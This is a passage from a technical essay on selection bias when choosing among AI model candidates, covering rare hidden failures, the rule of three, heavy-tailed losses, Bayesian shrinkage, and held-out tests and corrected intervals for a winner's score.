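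Further rounds of selection can undo earlier gains if luck persists between rounds. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill, and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. When each firm kept the luck it first drew, and luck followed a very heavy-tailed distribution, the share of highly skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%, where it had started. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share kept rising, even with heavy tails.

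Extra rounds of testing help expose rare failures if each round uses new, randomly sampled tasks. A candidate that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has only an 8% chance of completing five rounds of 500 tasks without a failure. If each round repeats the same 500 tasks and the candidates behave the same way each time, the extra rounds reveal nothing new. They also reveal nothing new about a failure that depends on a situation none of the tasks contain, because the candidate's failure rate on the test is then zero, however often it fails in use.

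### When the hidden loss levels off and when it grows

For identical candidates, there is a limit to the overestimate that rare failures can cause. In the all-risky pool, the best possible score is 1.02, which a candidate gets if it has no failures in the test. The true score is 0.92, so the overestimate can't exceed 0.10, which is the whole expected loss from failures. The average overestimate is zero with one candidate, 0.067 with two, 0.098 with five, and 0.100 to three decimal places with ten or more. Errors that follow a bell curve have no such limit, because a larger group can always produce a luckier candidate.

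The ceiling depends on the candidate, though, and a larger pool may include some with larger hidden risks. Suppose each one-in-1,000 chance of losing 100 still adds 0.02 to earnings, but the candidates now have different failure rates. Let these rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of one in 1,000, so that higher rates are progressively rarer. The winner is almost always the candidate with the highest failure rate among those that had no failures in the test.

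The test removes many of the worst candidates. Among those with no failures in the test, failure rates again follow an exponential distribution, but with an average of one in 1,500. The highest of these rates still grows in proportion to ln K, and the winner's average loss from failures the test missed grows with it.

| Candidates (K) | Hidden loss, identical candidates | Hidden loss, varied risk | Winner's true score, varied risk |
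| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The average candidate in the varied pool has a true score of 0.92, so selection does harm from the start, and each tenfold increase in K lowers the selected candidate's true score by about another 0.12. The harm would stop growing if no candidate could fail more often than some maximum rate. It also grows only if riskier candidates do better on ordinary tasks. If failure rates vary in the same way but every candidate scores 1.00 on ordinary tasks, the hidden loss is 0.067 for every K in the table, which is less than the average candidate's 0.10.

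Differences in the size of the loss are harder to control than differences in its frequency. A candidate that could lose 10,000 once in 1,000 tasks is as likely to get through the test without a failure as one that could lose 100 at the same rate. If a larger possible loss comes with a slightly higher ordinary score, as it might for an agent with access to more of a company's systems, the test doesn't filter out the candidates with the largest possible losses.

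### What a clean record can rule out

A clean record on n tasks puts an upper bound on a candidate's likely failure rate, p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, this gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace the rule to articles by Thomas Louis in 1981 and by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983. The approximation is good for n above 30. For 500 tasks it gives 0.6%, or one failure in 167 tasks.

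The rule became popular in medicine, where a short run of successes can look like proof of safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a dye used in medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients had received a new one without any reaction. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. A developer who replaces a long-used model with a new one after a few hundred tasks without a failure has equally weak evidence that the new model is safer.

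The rule of three applies to a candidate fixed in advance, but not to a winner picked from many, because the winner may have been picked for having no failures in the test. Suppose 100 candidates all fail slightly more often than 0.6% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 500 tasks without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. A developer who keeps that candidate and applies the rule would wrongly report a failure rate below 0.6%.

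The correction is to choose a bound b high enough that probably no candidate with a failure rate above b has a clean record. Each such candidate has a clean record with probability at most e^(−nb). There are at most K of them, so the chance that any does is at most K × e^(−nb). Setting this to 0.05 gives

b = ln(K/0.05)/n.

For K = 1 this is the rule of three again. For 100 candidates and 500 tasks it is 7.6/500, or 1.5%.

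| Candidates (K) | 95% upper bound after 500 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for a bound of one in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5,300 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 9,900 |

The bound grows slowly with K. It holds however the candidates' failures are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. It is higher than necessary when the candidates are near-copies that tend to fail on the same tasks. If the winner then completes 500 new tasks without a failure, the rule of three applies to those tasks, because it was chosen before they began.

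Neither bound is an estimate of the failure rate. Every candidate with no failures on the same test gets the same bound, so the bound can't help a developer choose between them. Multiplying 0.6% by a loss of 100 gives an expected loss of 0.60 per task, which is six times the true figure for the risky candidates and far too high for the safe ones. Winkler and colleagues argue for using prior knowledge of likely failure rates, because a bound that looks cautious can mislead when used in a further calculation.

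*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) examines the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives a cautious upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, but using that bound understated Casey's risk. It gave only a 1.7% chance that she had the disorder, whereas the paper's best estimate of the rate, which was lower, gave 5.3%.

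### Losses with a heavy tail

So far every failure has caused the same loss. Real losses vary, and if their distribution has a heavy tail, a test can record hundreds of losses and still miss the ones that make up much of the total. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, used here again, with tail index α and a smallest loss of 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−α). The average loss is α/(α − 1), which is 3 at a tail index of 1.5 and 11 at 1.1. At an index of 1 or below, the average is infinite.

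Let M be the largest loss that the test records. Losses above M contribute α/(α − 1) × M^(1−α) to the true average. Dividing by the average itself gives the unseen share, which is the part of the expected loss that comes from losses larger than any in the test:

unseen share = M^(1−α).

In a test with n losses, M is typically close to the level that one loss in n exceeds. Setting M^(−α) = 1/n gives M = n^(1/α) and an unseen share of about n^(−(1−1/α)). With 1,000 losses, the unseen share is about 10% at a tail index of 1.5 and 53% at 1.1.

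Among 1,000 candidates with the same loss distribution, the luckiest is the one whose largest recorded loss is smallest. The probability that all n of a candidate's losses stay below M is about e^(−n × M^(−α)). This equals 1/K when n × M^(−α) = ln K, so the luckiest of K candidates has an unseen share of about (ln K/n)^(1−1/α). With K = 1,000, that is 19% at α = 1.5 and 64% at α = 1.1. At α = 1.5, the largest recorded loss is about 100 for a typical candidate and about 28 for the luckiest.

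These formulas use typical values of M, so they need checking. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, derived the average contribution of losses above the largest one observed. For a single candidate, his formula gives average unseen shares of 9% and 51%, close to the 10% and 53% from the approximate formulas. Averaging in the same way for the luckiest of 1,000 candidates gives 19.5% and 64%.

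Developers normally compare average losses rather than maximum losses. For a single candidate, the recorded average is unbiased as long as the true average is finite. When large losses are rare, most tests give too low an average, and a few that happen to include an enormous loss give one that is far too high. Taleb therefore goes too far when he writes that the sample average will necessarily underestimate the true one in such cases. The table compares the unseen share with the amount by which the recorded average falls short, both for the median test and for the candidate with the lowest recorded average among 1,000.

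| Tail index | Unseen share, typical candidate | Unseen share, luckiest of 1,000 | Shortfall in recorded average, median test | Shortfall in recorded average, lowest of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 10% | 19% | 4% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 64% | 45% | 66% |

The two measures nearly agree for the luckiest candidate. On either measure, the tail index matters more than the number of candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 1,000 adds 9 to 21 percentage points, while lowering the index from 1.5 to 1.1 adds 41 to 45. At an index of 1.5, even the luckiest of 10^60 candidates would have a smaller unseen share than an ordinary candidate has at 1.1.

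When losses are heavy-tailed, extra candidates have little effect because a lucky candidate can avoid the huge losses but still incurs the ordinary ones. The average of many such losses approximately follows a one-sided stable distribution. *On tails of symmetric and totally asymmetric α-stable distributions* (2018) gives a formula showing that this distribution's lower tail is thinner than a bell curve's. The average loss of the luckiest of K candidates therefore falls below its expected value by an amount that grows roughly as the cube root of ln K when the distribution's index is 1.5 and as the eleventh root when it is 1.1, compared with the square root for bell-curve errors.

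Longer tests also help less than usual. Halving the unseen share takes eight times as many losses at an index of 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at 1.1. The n in these formulas counts losses, which may be much rarer than tasks. If only one task in 100 causes a loss, a test of 1,000 tasks records about ten losses, and the same approximation gives typical unseen shares of 46% at an index of 1.5 and 81% at 1.1.

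Real losses have an upper limit, since an agent can't lose more than its owner has. But even if no loss could exceed a million times the smallest one, the typical unseen share at an index of 1.1 would fall only from 53% to 40%. Cirillo and Taleb met the same problem with deaths in wars, which also have an upper limit. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the historical record and used it to estimate the true average death toll of wars above various thresholds. For the lower thresholds, the estimate was almost three times the recorded average.

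## Theory: correcting the winner's score by shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects a winner's score by starting from a *prior*, an assumed probability distribution for a candidate's true score before anyone has seen its test result. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the result to give a *posterior*, the distribution of the true score given the observed one. Smith and Winkler describe such methods as "disciplined skepticism". Cirillo and Taleb similarly corrected a misleading record of war deaths by making an assumption about the distribution behind it.

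### The normal model

Suppose true scores follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and each observed score V is the true score μ plus bell-curve noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so the posterior density of μ is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another bell curve. Collecting the terms in μ gives

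posterior mean = (m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = m + R(V − m)

posterior variance = 1/(1/τ² + 1/σ²) = Rσ²,

where R = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the reliability. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed score, and each weight is one divided by the corresponding variance.

In the earlier example of 100 candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of one point around 80%, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance on 500 tasks is 3.2. The weights are 1 and 0.31, which give the same R of 0.24 as before. A typical winner's score of 85.1% becomes a posterior mean of 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the developer needs a true score of at least 83%, the raw score is 2.1 points above the threshold, but the posterior probability that the true score reaches it is only about 2%.

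Now suppose the developer picks the candidate k with the highest posterior mean, μ̂_k. Once the scores are known, k and μ̂_k are fixed, and the average of μ_k given those scores is μ̂_k by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero:

E[μ̂_k − μ_k] = E[μ̂_k − E(μ_k | V)] = 0.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that sets out this proof, adds that choosing k is at least as good on average as picking the highest raw score. This is because, given the scores, no other candidate has a higher expected true score than k.

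The post also raises the question of how the winner's raw score can be biased and its posterior mean unbiased under a very wide prior, when R is close to one and the two are almost the same. If true scores really varied that widely, the best candidate would usually be far ahead and luck would rarely decide the winner, so the raw score would have little bias. The bias returns when a developer uses a wide prior for candidates that are actually close together.

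Shrinkage underestimates exceptional candidates. One with a true score of 83% gets a posterior mean of 80.7% on average, which is 2.3 points too low. The correction is right on average across all candidates with a given observed score, and most candidates with very high observed scores are more ordinary ones that got lucky.

### Why the number of candidates drops out

The formula for the posterior mean doesn't contain K, the number of candidates, so a developer who tests one candidate and a developer who tests 100 should draw the same conclusion about a system that scores 85% if both start with the same correct prior. The winner of 100 candidates loses more points to shrinkage than the winner of ten only because its score is usually higher.

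The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that the posterior for a candidate's true score is the same whether somebody chose the candidate in advance or because of the observed scores, since the posterior already takes those scores into account. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Selection discards some combinations of true and observed scores and multiplies the probability of all the others by the same constant. That constant cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed scores.

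*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) checked the result by simulation. Each run had ten drugs, with a variance of 1 in their true effects and 4 in the measurement noise, so R was 0.2. In 500 runs Senn recorded a drug chosen at random, and in another 500 the drug with the highest measurement. The slope of true effect against measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners.

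The result seems strange because a prior contains more information than people tend to realise. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, compares having a prior to having already seen thousands of treatments, each measured on an enormous sample, so the other nine drugs in the experiment add almost no information.

The argument fails if the ten results come from the same candidate. Suppose a developer runs one model on ten separate sets of 500 tasks and reports only the best run. With the same prior as before, the best run's score is 2.8 points too high on average, and ordinary shrinkage still leaves it 0.7 points too high. The developer should use all ten runs or, if only the best score is available, a formula that accounts for it being the best of ten. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, gives a similar example about university admissions. Estimating each admitted student's ability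 from an exam grade needs no adjustment for selection, but estimating the whole school's average ability from the admitted students' grades does.

### Learning the prior from the candidates

A developer rarely knows m and τ² in advance, but can estimate them from the candidates' scores, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. The average score estimates m. The variance of the observed scores estimates τ² + σ², so subtracting the noise variance σ² gives an estimate of τ². In the example, this estimate is 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.0.

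This works much better with many candidates. The estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 0.6 with 100 candidates and about 2 with ten. With ten, the estimate is also negative about a third of the time. A negative estimate is usually replaced with zero, which gives every candidate the group average as its corrected score.

When candidates are tested on the same tasks, their errors can be correlated, and only the noise they don't share affects the differences between their scores. If the correlation is 0.7, that noise has a variance of only 0.96, and the observed scores have a variance of about 1.96. A developer who subtracted the full noise variance of 3.2 would get a negative estimate of the variance in true performance and wrongly conclude that all the candidates were equally good. Subtracting 0.96 gives the correct estimate, and R is 0.51, rather than the 0.24 it would be with independent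 errors. Shrinkage corrects only the winner's lead over the group average. If the tasks were unusually easy, that average is also too high, and shrinking towards it does not correct the error.

The best-known estimator of this kind is the *James–Stein estimator*. For K estimates with a noise variance of one, it multiplies each estimate Vᵢ by 1 − (K − 2)/ΣVᵢ², which pulls them towards zero. Willard James and Charles Stein proved that with three or more estimates, this gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. As *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains, it is also the posterior mean under a normal prior whose variance is estimated from the data. A version that shrinks towards the group average replaces K − 2 with K − 3.

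James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error across all candidates, but not the error in the winner's score alone. Suppose 99 candidates have a true score of 80% and one has a true score of 90%. The variance of these true scores is about 1, the same as in the bell-curve example, so the estimator keeps only about a quarter of each candidate's lead over the average. If the best candidate's observed score is also 90%, the estimator wrongly lowers it to about 82.6%.

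*Hierarchical models* give m and τ² priors of their own, so uncertainty about them carries over into the corrected scores. They can also represent families of candidates, such as fine-tunes of the same base model. In an example from Senn, true values have an overall mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.5, the winner scores 3 and the others average 1. If the candidates are unrelated, the winner's posterior mean is 2. If 100 candidates come from one family, Senn's formula gives 1.0 when all the variance in true values lies between families, because the family's members are then equally good. It gives 2.0 when half the variance lies between families and 2.2 when a tenth does. The last figure is above 2 because the other candidates' scores are evidence that the family is good.

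With data from only one family, the developer has to supply the split between families from past experience. Dawid told readers of Senn's 2013 post that selecting after seeing the data can make conclusions far more sensitive to the choice of prior.

Andrew Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu applied a hierarchical model to a different version of the problem in their 2007 paper. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* explains that Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options, whereas the 2007 paper studied the average over many choices between two options. A developer faces the second problem when choosing the better of two prompts separately for each of 50 languages and then reporting the average of the winning scores. If both prompts have a true score of 80% in every language and the test has 100 tasks per language, that average will be 2.3 points too high. Averaging doesn't remove the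 bias, because the bias is upward in every language. A hierarchical model uses all 50 comparisons to estimate how much the prompts really differ. Gelman, Rogard and Lu also tried the bootstrap, a correction based on simulated repetitions of the test.

Empirical Bayes requires the losers' scores as well as the winner's. Suppose ten developers each test 100 candidates like those in the example and publish only the best score. The published scores average about 85%, and shrinking them towards that average leaves them 3.9 points too high, because the model wrongly treats published winners as ordinary candidates. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) points out that the posterior corrects for selection only if the model is well specified.

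### Large leads and heavy-tailed priors

A bell-curve prior shrinks every lead by the same proportion. Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956, works for a prior of any shape. If p(V) is the density of observed scores across all candidates and the noise follows a bell curve,

E[μ | V] = V + σ² × d/dV log p(V).

The derivation starts by writing p(V) as the average of the noise density over all possible true scores. Differentiating the noise density at V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ², so p′(V) = p(V) × (E[μ | V] − V)/σ². Solving for E[μ | V] gives the formula.

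The correction depends on how steeply the density falls at the winner's score. A steep fall means slightly worse candidates are much more common than slightly better ones, so a high score is probably due more to luck. If p is a bell curve with variance s², the slope of its logarithm is −(V − m)/s², and the formula reduces to the normal model. For high scores, the correction is close to a constant number of points if true scores have an exponential upper tail, and gets smaller as the lead grows if they have a power-law tail.

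*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) proposed estimating p directly from the observed scores, which avoids having to specify the prior. García Rasines describes a simulation with 1,000 true values drawn from an exponential distribution, in which Efron fitted a smooth curve to log p and used it to correct the 20 highest and 20 lowest estimates. Geneticists use the same approach to correct the apparent effects of gene variants, according to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*. A developer with only 20 candidates has a harder task, because the slope of log p matters most at the top of the range, where there may be only one score.

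The shape of the prior matters most for large leads. The table compares two priors for a 500-task test, both with the same mean and a variance of 1. The first is a bell curve. The second mixes two bell curves, with 98% of candidates' true scores drawn from one with a standard deviation of 0.7 points and 2% from one with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Observed lead over the average (points) | Expected true lead, bell-curve prior | Expected true lead, prior with 2% outliers |
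| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 8.9 |

Under the second prior, a three-point lead is nearly all luck, but a model with an eight-point lead is probably one of the rare outliers.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines what such priors imply for the design of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. If the quality of new ideas doesn't have a very heavy tail, a company should run a few large experiments. If most of the gains come from rare big successes, it should try more ideas, with smaller samples if necessary. A developer who has 50,000 task runs to allocate faces a similar choice between testing 100 candidates on 500 tasks each and testing 1,000 candidates on 50 each.

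If the noise is also heavy-tailed, as with a faulty grader, a statistical model that combines a heavy-tailed prior with bell-curve noise will attribute a high score caused by a grading error to exceptional ability.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If the models' scores are equally noisy and the models share a common prior, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking. It affects only decisions that depend on the score itself, such as whether the winner is worth its extra running costs. The ranking can change when some models have taken longer tests than others.

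Suppose true scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of two points. Candidate A solves 44 of 50 tasks, and candidate B solves 420 of 500.

| Candidate | Tasks | Observed score | Noise variance | R | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 88% | 32 | 0.11 | 80.9% |
| B | 500 | 84% | 3.2 | 0.56 | 82.2% |

B is the better choice, with a 72% probability of having the higher true score. A would have needed 50 out of 50 just to draw level with B.

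The prior needn't be very accurate for this purpose. B stays ahead unless the standard deviation of true scores is more than about five points, and a developer with a few dozen well-tested candidates can usually tell whether it is that large. If a developer often had to choose between one candidate tested on 50 tasks and one tested on 500, picking the higher raw score would give a true score 0.49 points above the group average, compared with 0.65 for picking the higher posterior mean.

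The ranking can also change when candidates have different priors. A fine-tune from a family that has done well may be a better choice than a model that scored slightly higher but comes from a family with a poor record.

### Clean records and the beta prior

A bell curve is a poor prior for failure rates, which can't be negative and may be very close to zero. Statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density at a failure rate p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). If a candidate fails f times in n tasks, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by p^f(1 − p)^(n−f). The result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + f, b + n − f), with a mean of

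(a + f)/(a + b + n).

This is also shrinkage. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean a/(a + b), with weight a + b, and the observed failure rate f/n, with weight n. The prior therefore has the same weight as a + b imaginary tasks, of which a were failures.

The next table compares two priors that both have a mean failure rate of 1%.

| | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
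| Candidates that fail less than once in 10,000 tasks | 1% | 52% |
| Candidates that fail more than once in 20 tasks | 0.6% | 6% |
| Candidates with no failures in 500 tasks | 17% | 67% |
| Expected failure rate after 500 clean tasks | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Expected failure rate after one failure in 500 tasks | 0.33% | 0.22% |

Under the second prior, most candidates are very safe and a few are very unsafe. A 500-task test easily exposes the very unsafe ones, so a clean record is much more reassuring. The two estimates differ by a factor of 8.5 after a clean record, but only 1.5 after a single failure.

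After a large number n of clean tasks, the expected failure rate is about a/n, so the ratio between the two priors' estimates approaches ten as n grows. For an expected rate of one in 10,000, a developer needs 9,900 clean tasks under Beta(1, 99) but only 990 under Beta(0.1, 9.9). A clean record shows that the failure rate is probably not much above 1/n, but how far below 1/n it is likely to be depends on the prior.

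The other candidates' results can help show which prior is right. After a 500-task test, about 17 out of 100 candidates should have clean records under the first prior, and about 67 under the second. This check stops working when failures are so rare that nearly every candidate has a clean record. If 100 candidates each have a failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that none of them fails in 500 tasks each. At a rate of one in ten million, the chance is 99.5%. A pool with no failures is therefore weak evidence for the lower rate, even though a system with that rate would be a hundred times safer.

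The upper bound derived from the rule of three rises with the number of candidates, K, but a posterior from a correct prior doesn't. That prior must include any link between failures and ordinary performance. In the earlier example, one candidate in 100 takes a gamble that raises its ordinary earnings from 1.00 to 1.02 per task. A clean record alone lowers the probability that a candidate is the risky one from 1% to 0.6%, but a candidate that also earned 1.02 in a test without other noise is certainly the risky one. A beta prior applied only to the failure count would leave out this link.

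### When the prior is wrong or unknown

The proof of zero disappointment requires the developer's prior to match the real distribution of true scores. Under the normal model, if the developer uses a reliability of R′ when the correct value is R, the remaining overestimate is (R′ − R) × s × e_K. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's raw score is 3.9 points too high. A developer who assumes that true scores vary by two points, when they actually vary by one, still overestimates the winner's true score by 1.6 points. One who assumes they vary by half a point underestimates it by 0.9, and one who simply reports the group average underestimates it by only 1.2. In this model, whenever R is below one half, any shrinkage towards the correct mean leaves a smaller average error than no shrinkage.

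A prior with the wrong mean can cause a larger error. If the developer uses an average of 75% from an older project when the correct value is 80%, the winner's corrected score will be 3.8 points too low on average. This is a good reason to use the average of the current candidates.

García Rasines points out that under selection, a very wide prior amounts to a strong assumption about the candidates, even though it may look modest because it leaves the estimate to be determined by the data.

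Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a more basic objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The Bayesian remedy requires a prior, and in many important decisions nobody has the data to construct one, so people guess. Three people who all think something is unlikely may put its probability at 10%, 1% and 0.001%, and when the stakes are high these numbers can lead to very different decisions. The calculation looks rigorous, but the options it ranks highest may be those with the most mistaken guesses. Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He recommends looking for options that do well under several different models, asking experts and favouring projects with measurable results.

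A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay replied that these alternatives suffer from the same curse. If a developer picks the option that looks good under the most models, luck has probably inflated the number of favourable models too. Anyone who distrusts the top estimate still has to decide how much to distrust it, and a prior makes that judgement explicit. Christian Smith answered that any particular prior is often very hard to defend, and that people may not even know how unreliable each estimate is.

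Christian Smith's objection is weak for average test scores, because the number of tasks largely determines the noise, the other candidates provide data for the prior, and a developer can retest the winner. Smith himself says that the Bayesian method may be excellent for organisations with plenty of past estimates and measured results. Online companies are in this position. Mudd and colleagues compared estimates from 167 experiments with the results of repeat experiments. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12%, and a version that could shrink each estimate by a different amount reduced it by 21%. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (2019) estimated how much to shrink the results of 226 Facebook tests by predicting one part of each experiment from another. The squared error of this method was 44% lower than that of the raw estimates and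 18% lower than that of James–Stein shrinkage. These figures cover whole collections of experiments, so they don't show how accurate the winners' corrected scores were.

The objection is much stronger for very rare failures, because the choice between a = 1 and a = 0.1 can change the answer tenfold, and a pool of clean records may contain no evidence about which is right. Similarly, GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its own adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct, because it typically can't observe the true values.

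In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. Bayesian guarantees usually require at least one of the hypotheses under consideration to be exactly true, which Demski thinks is unrealistic because the world is more complicated than any model of it. If none is exactly true, a Bayesian could repeatedly see estimates turn out too high and still not correct them. Demski argues that developers really need *calibration*, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size.

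He also doubts that averaging over several imperfect measures of value makes it safe to optimise hard. If a developer gives 30% weight to the right measure and 70% to others, the top-scoring candidate could be terrible on the right measure as long as it does well enough on the rest. In a reply below the post, a commenter, apparently Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, accepts that the true measure must be among the hypotheses. He argues that the loss would be limited if the developer also modelled how steeply value falls when something essential is missing. Demski agreed that such information helps, but not that it necessarily solves the whole problem.

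A developer choosing among AI candidates can partly calibrate the correction. After selecting 50 winners, the developer can compare their corrected scores with their later results and adjust the method if the scores were still too high. Demski cautions that calibration offers little protection for extreme values that people have rarely seen. *AISC team report*, which follows up his post, adds that optimisation tends to lead away from the cases with the most data, so the choice depends heavily on the prior. Past winners chosen from 100 candidates are weak evidence about the best of 10,000, especially if its score is higher than any the developer has seen.

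## Theory: fresh tests and intervals that allow for selection

Shrinkage needs a prior, and a developer may not have one worth trusting. The simplest remedy without a prior is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and score it again on a held-out test. Let w be the candidate with the highest score on the selection test and V′_w its score on the held-out test. The held-out tasks had no influence on the choice of w, so given the selection scores, w is simply one particular candidate taking a new test, and

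E[V′_w | selection scores] = μ_w.

The held-out score is therefore unbiased for any number of candidates and any error distribution, provided the held-out tasks are new and of the same kind as the selection tasks. If they are near-copies of the selection tasks, a candidate that was lucky in selection will also be lucky on the held-out tasks.

### The price of splitting

A fresh test takes little computing. Testing 100 candidates on 500 tasks takes 50,000 runs, and retesting only the winner on 500 new tasks adds 1% to that. But the developer has to hold out tasks for the fresh test, and those tasks can't help to choose the winner. Suppose the developer has only 500 tasks in all, and the true scores of 100 candidates vary by one point around 80%, as in the earlier example.

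| Tasks for choosing | Tasks held out | Winner's true lead over the average (points) | Standard error of the held-out score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 | 1.2 | no held-out score |
| 400 | 100 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Splitting the data evenly between choosing and testing lowers the winner's true lead by a quarter. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops corrections that let all the data be used for choosing. In its simulations, based on a trial of job training at 13 sites, choosing the best site on half the data reduced the average benefit at the chosen site by over 25%.

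A developer can recover some precision by *cross-fitting*, which means choosing a candidate on each half of the tasks, scoring it on the other half and averaging the two scores. But the developer may choose a different candidate on each half, and the average then combines the scores of both. If the developer deploys the candidate that scores highest across all 500 tasks, the cross-fitted score will be about 0.3 points too low on average, because that candidate is usually better than one chosen on 250.

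### Reusing the held-out tasks

A held-out test is fresh only the first time it is used. Suppose a developer is disappointed with the result, trains a new batch of candidates, and scores the new winner on the same held-out tasks. If the developer keeps doing this and reports the best of ten such scores, the held-out test has become a selection test with K = 10. If the ten finalists are equally good and their errors are independent, the reported score will be about 2.8 points too high.

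The bias can be much larger if the developer uses the held-out scores to build the next candidate. Suppose somebody submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 500 true-or-false questions. The best sheet will score about 56%. If they then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and make a new sheet from the most common answer to each question, the new sheet will score about 64%, although its true score is still 50%. The earlier limit of 6.8 points on the average overestimate for 100 candidates doesn't apply here, because the new sheet was built using the other sheets' scores. With this method, the overestimate grows at first roughly as the square root of the number of scores seen, far faster than √(ln K).

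The theory of such reuse dates from 2015, when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published *The reusable holdout* and Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published *The Ladder*. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* summarises the lesson that repeated queries to the same validation data can destroy statistical guarantees unless the reporting rules limit how much information leaks. Blum and Hardt's method limits these leaks on competition leaderboards by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. An automated research agent that tries hundreds of changes can also use separate tasks for searching, choosing among the finalists and measuring the final score.

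### Intervals for a winner

A developer with no tasks to spare for a fresh test can keep the original test and correct the interval around the winner's score. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable after selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* reports a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 tasks, in which this interval contained the winner's true score only 49.3% of the time. When it missed, the whole interval was above the true score.

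A corrected 95% interval can offer a conditional or an unconditional guarantee. If candidate 17 wins, a *conditional* guarantee means that the interval contains its true score in 95% of the repetitions of the test that candidate 17 wins. An *unconditional* guarantee means that the interval contains the winner's true score in 95% of all repetitions, whichever candidate wins. The interval can then be wrong every time a particular weak candidate wins, provided that this happens rarely. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that the conditional guarantee is strictly stronger. If it holds for every possible winner, it also holds on average over winners.

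The conditional method uses the fact that a winner must have beaten the runner-up. Let the winner score x and the runner-up L, with independent bell-curve errors of standard deviation σ. If the winner's true score is μ, the chance that it would score above x, given that it scored above L, is

Q((x − μ)/σ) / Q((L − μ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value above z. The 95% interval contains every μ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The point estimate is the μ that makes it 50%, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

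The table applies this to a winner that scored 85% on 500 tasks, with σ = 1.8 points. The usual interval would be 81.5% to 88.5% in every row.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80.0% | 85.0% | 81.3% to 88.5% |
| 84.0% | 83.4% | 73.0% to 88.3% |
| 84.8% | 74.1% | 26% to 87.0% |

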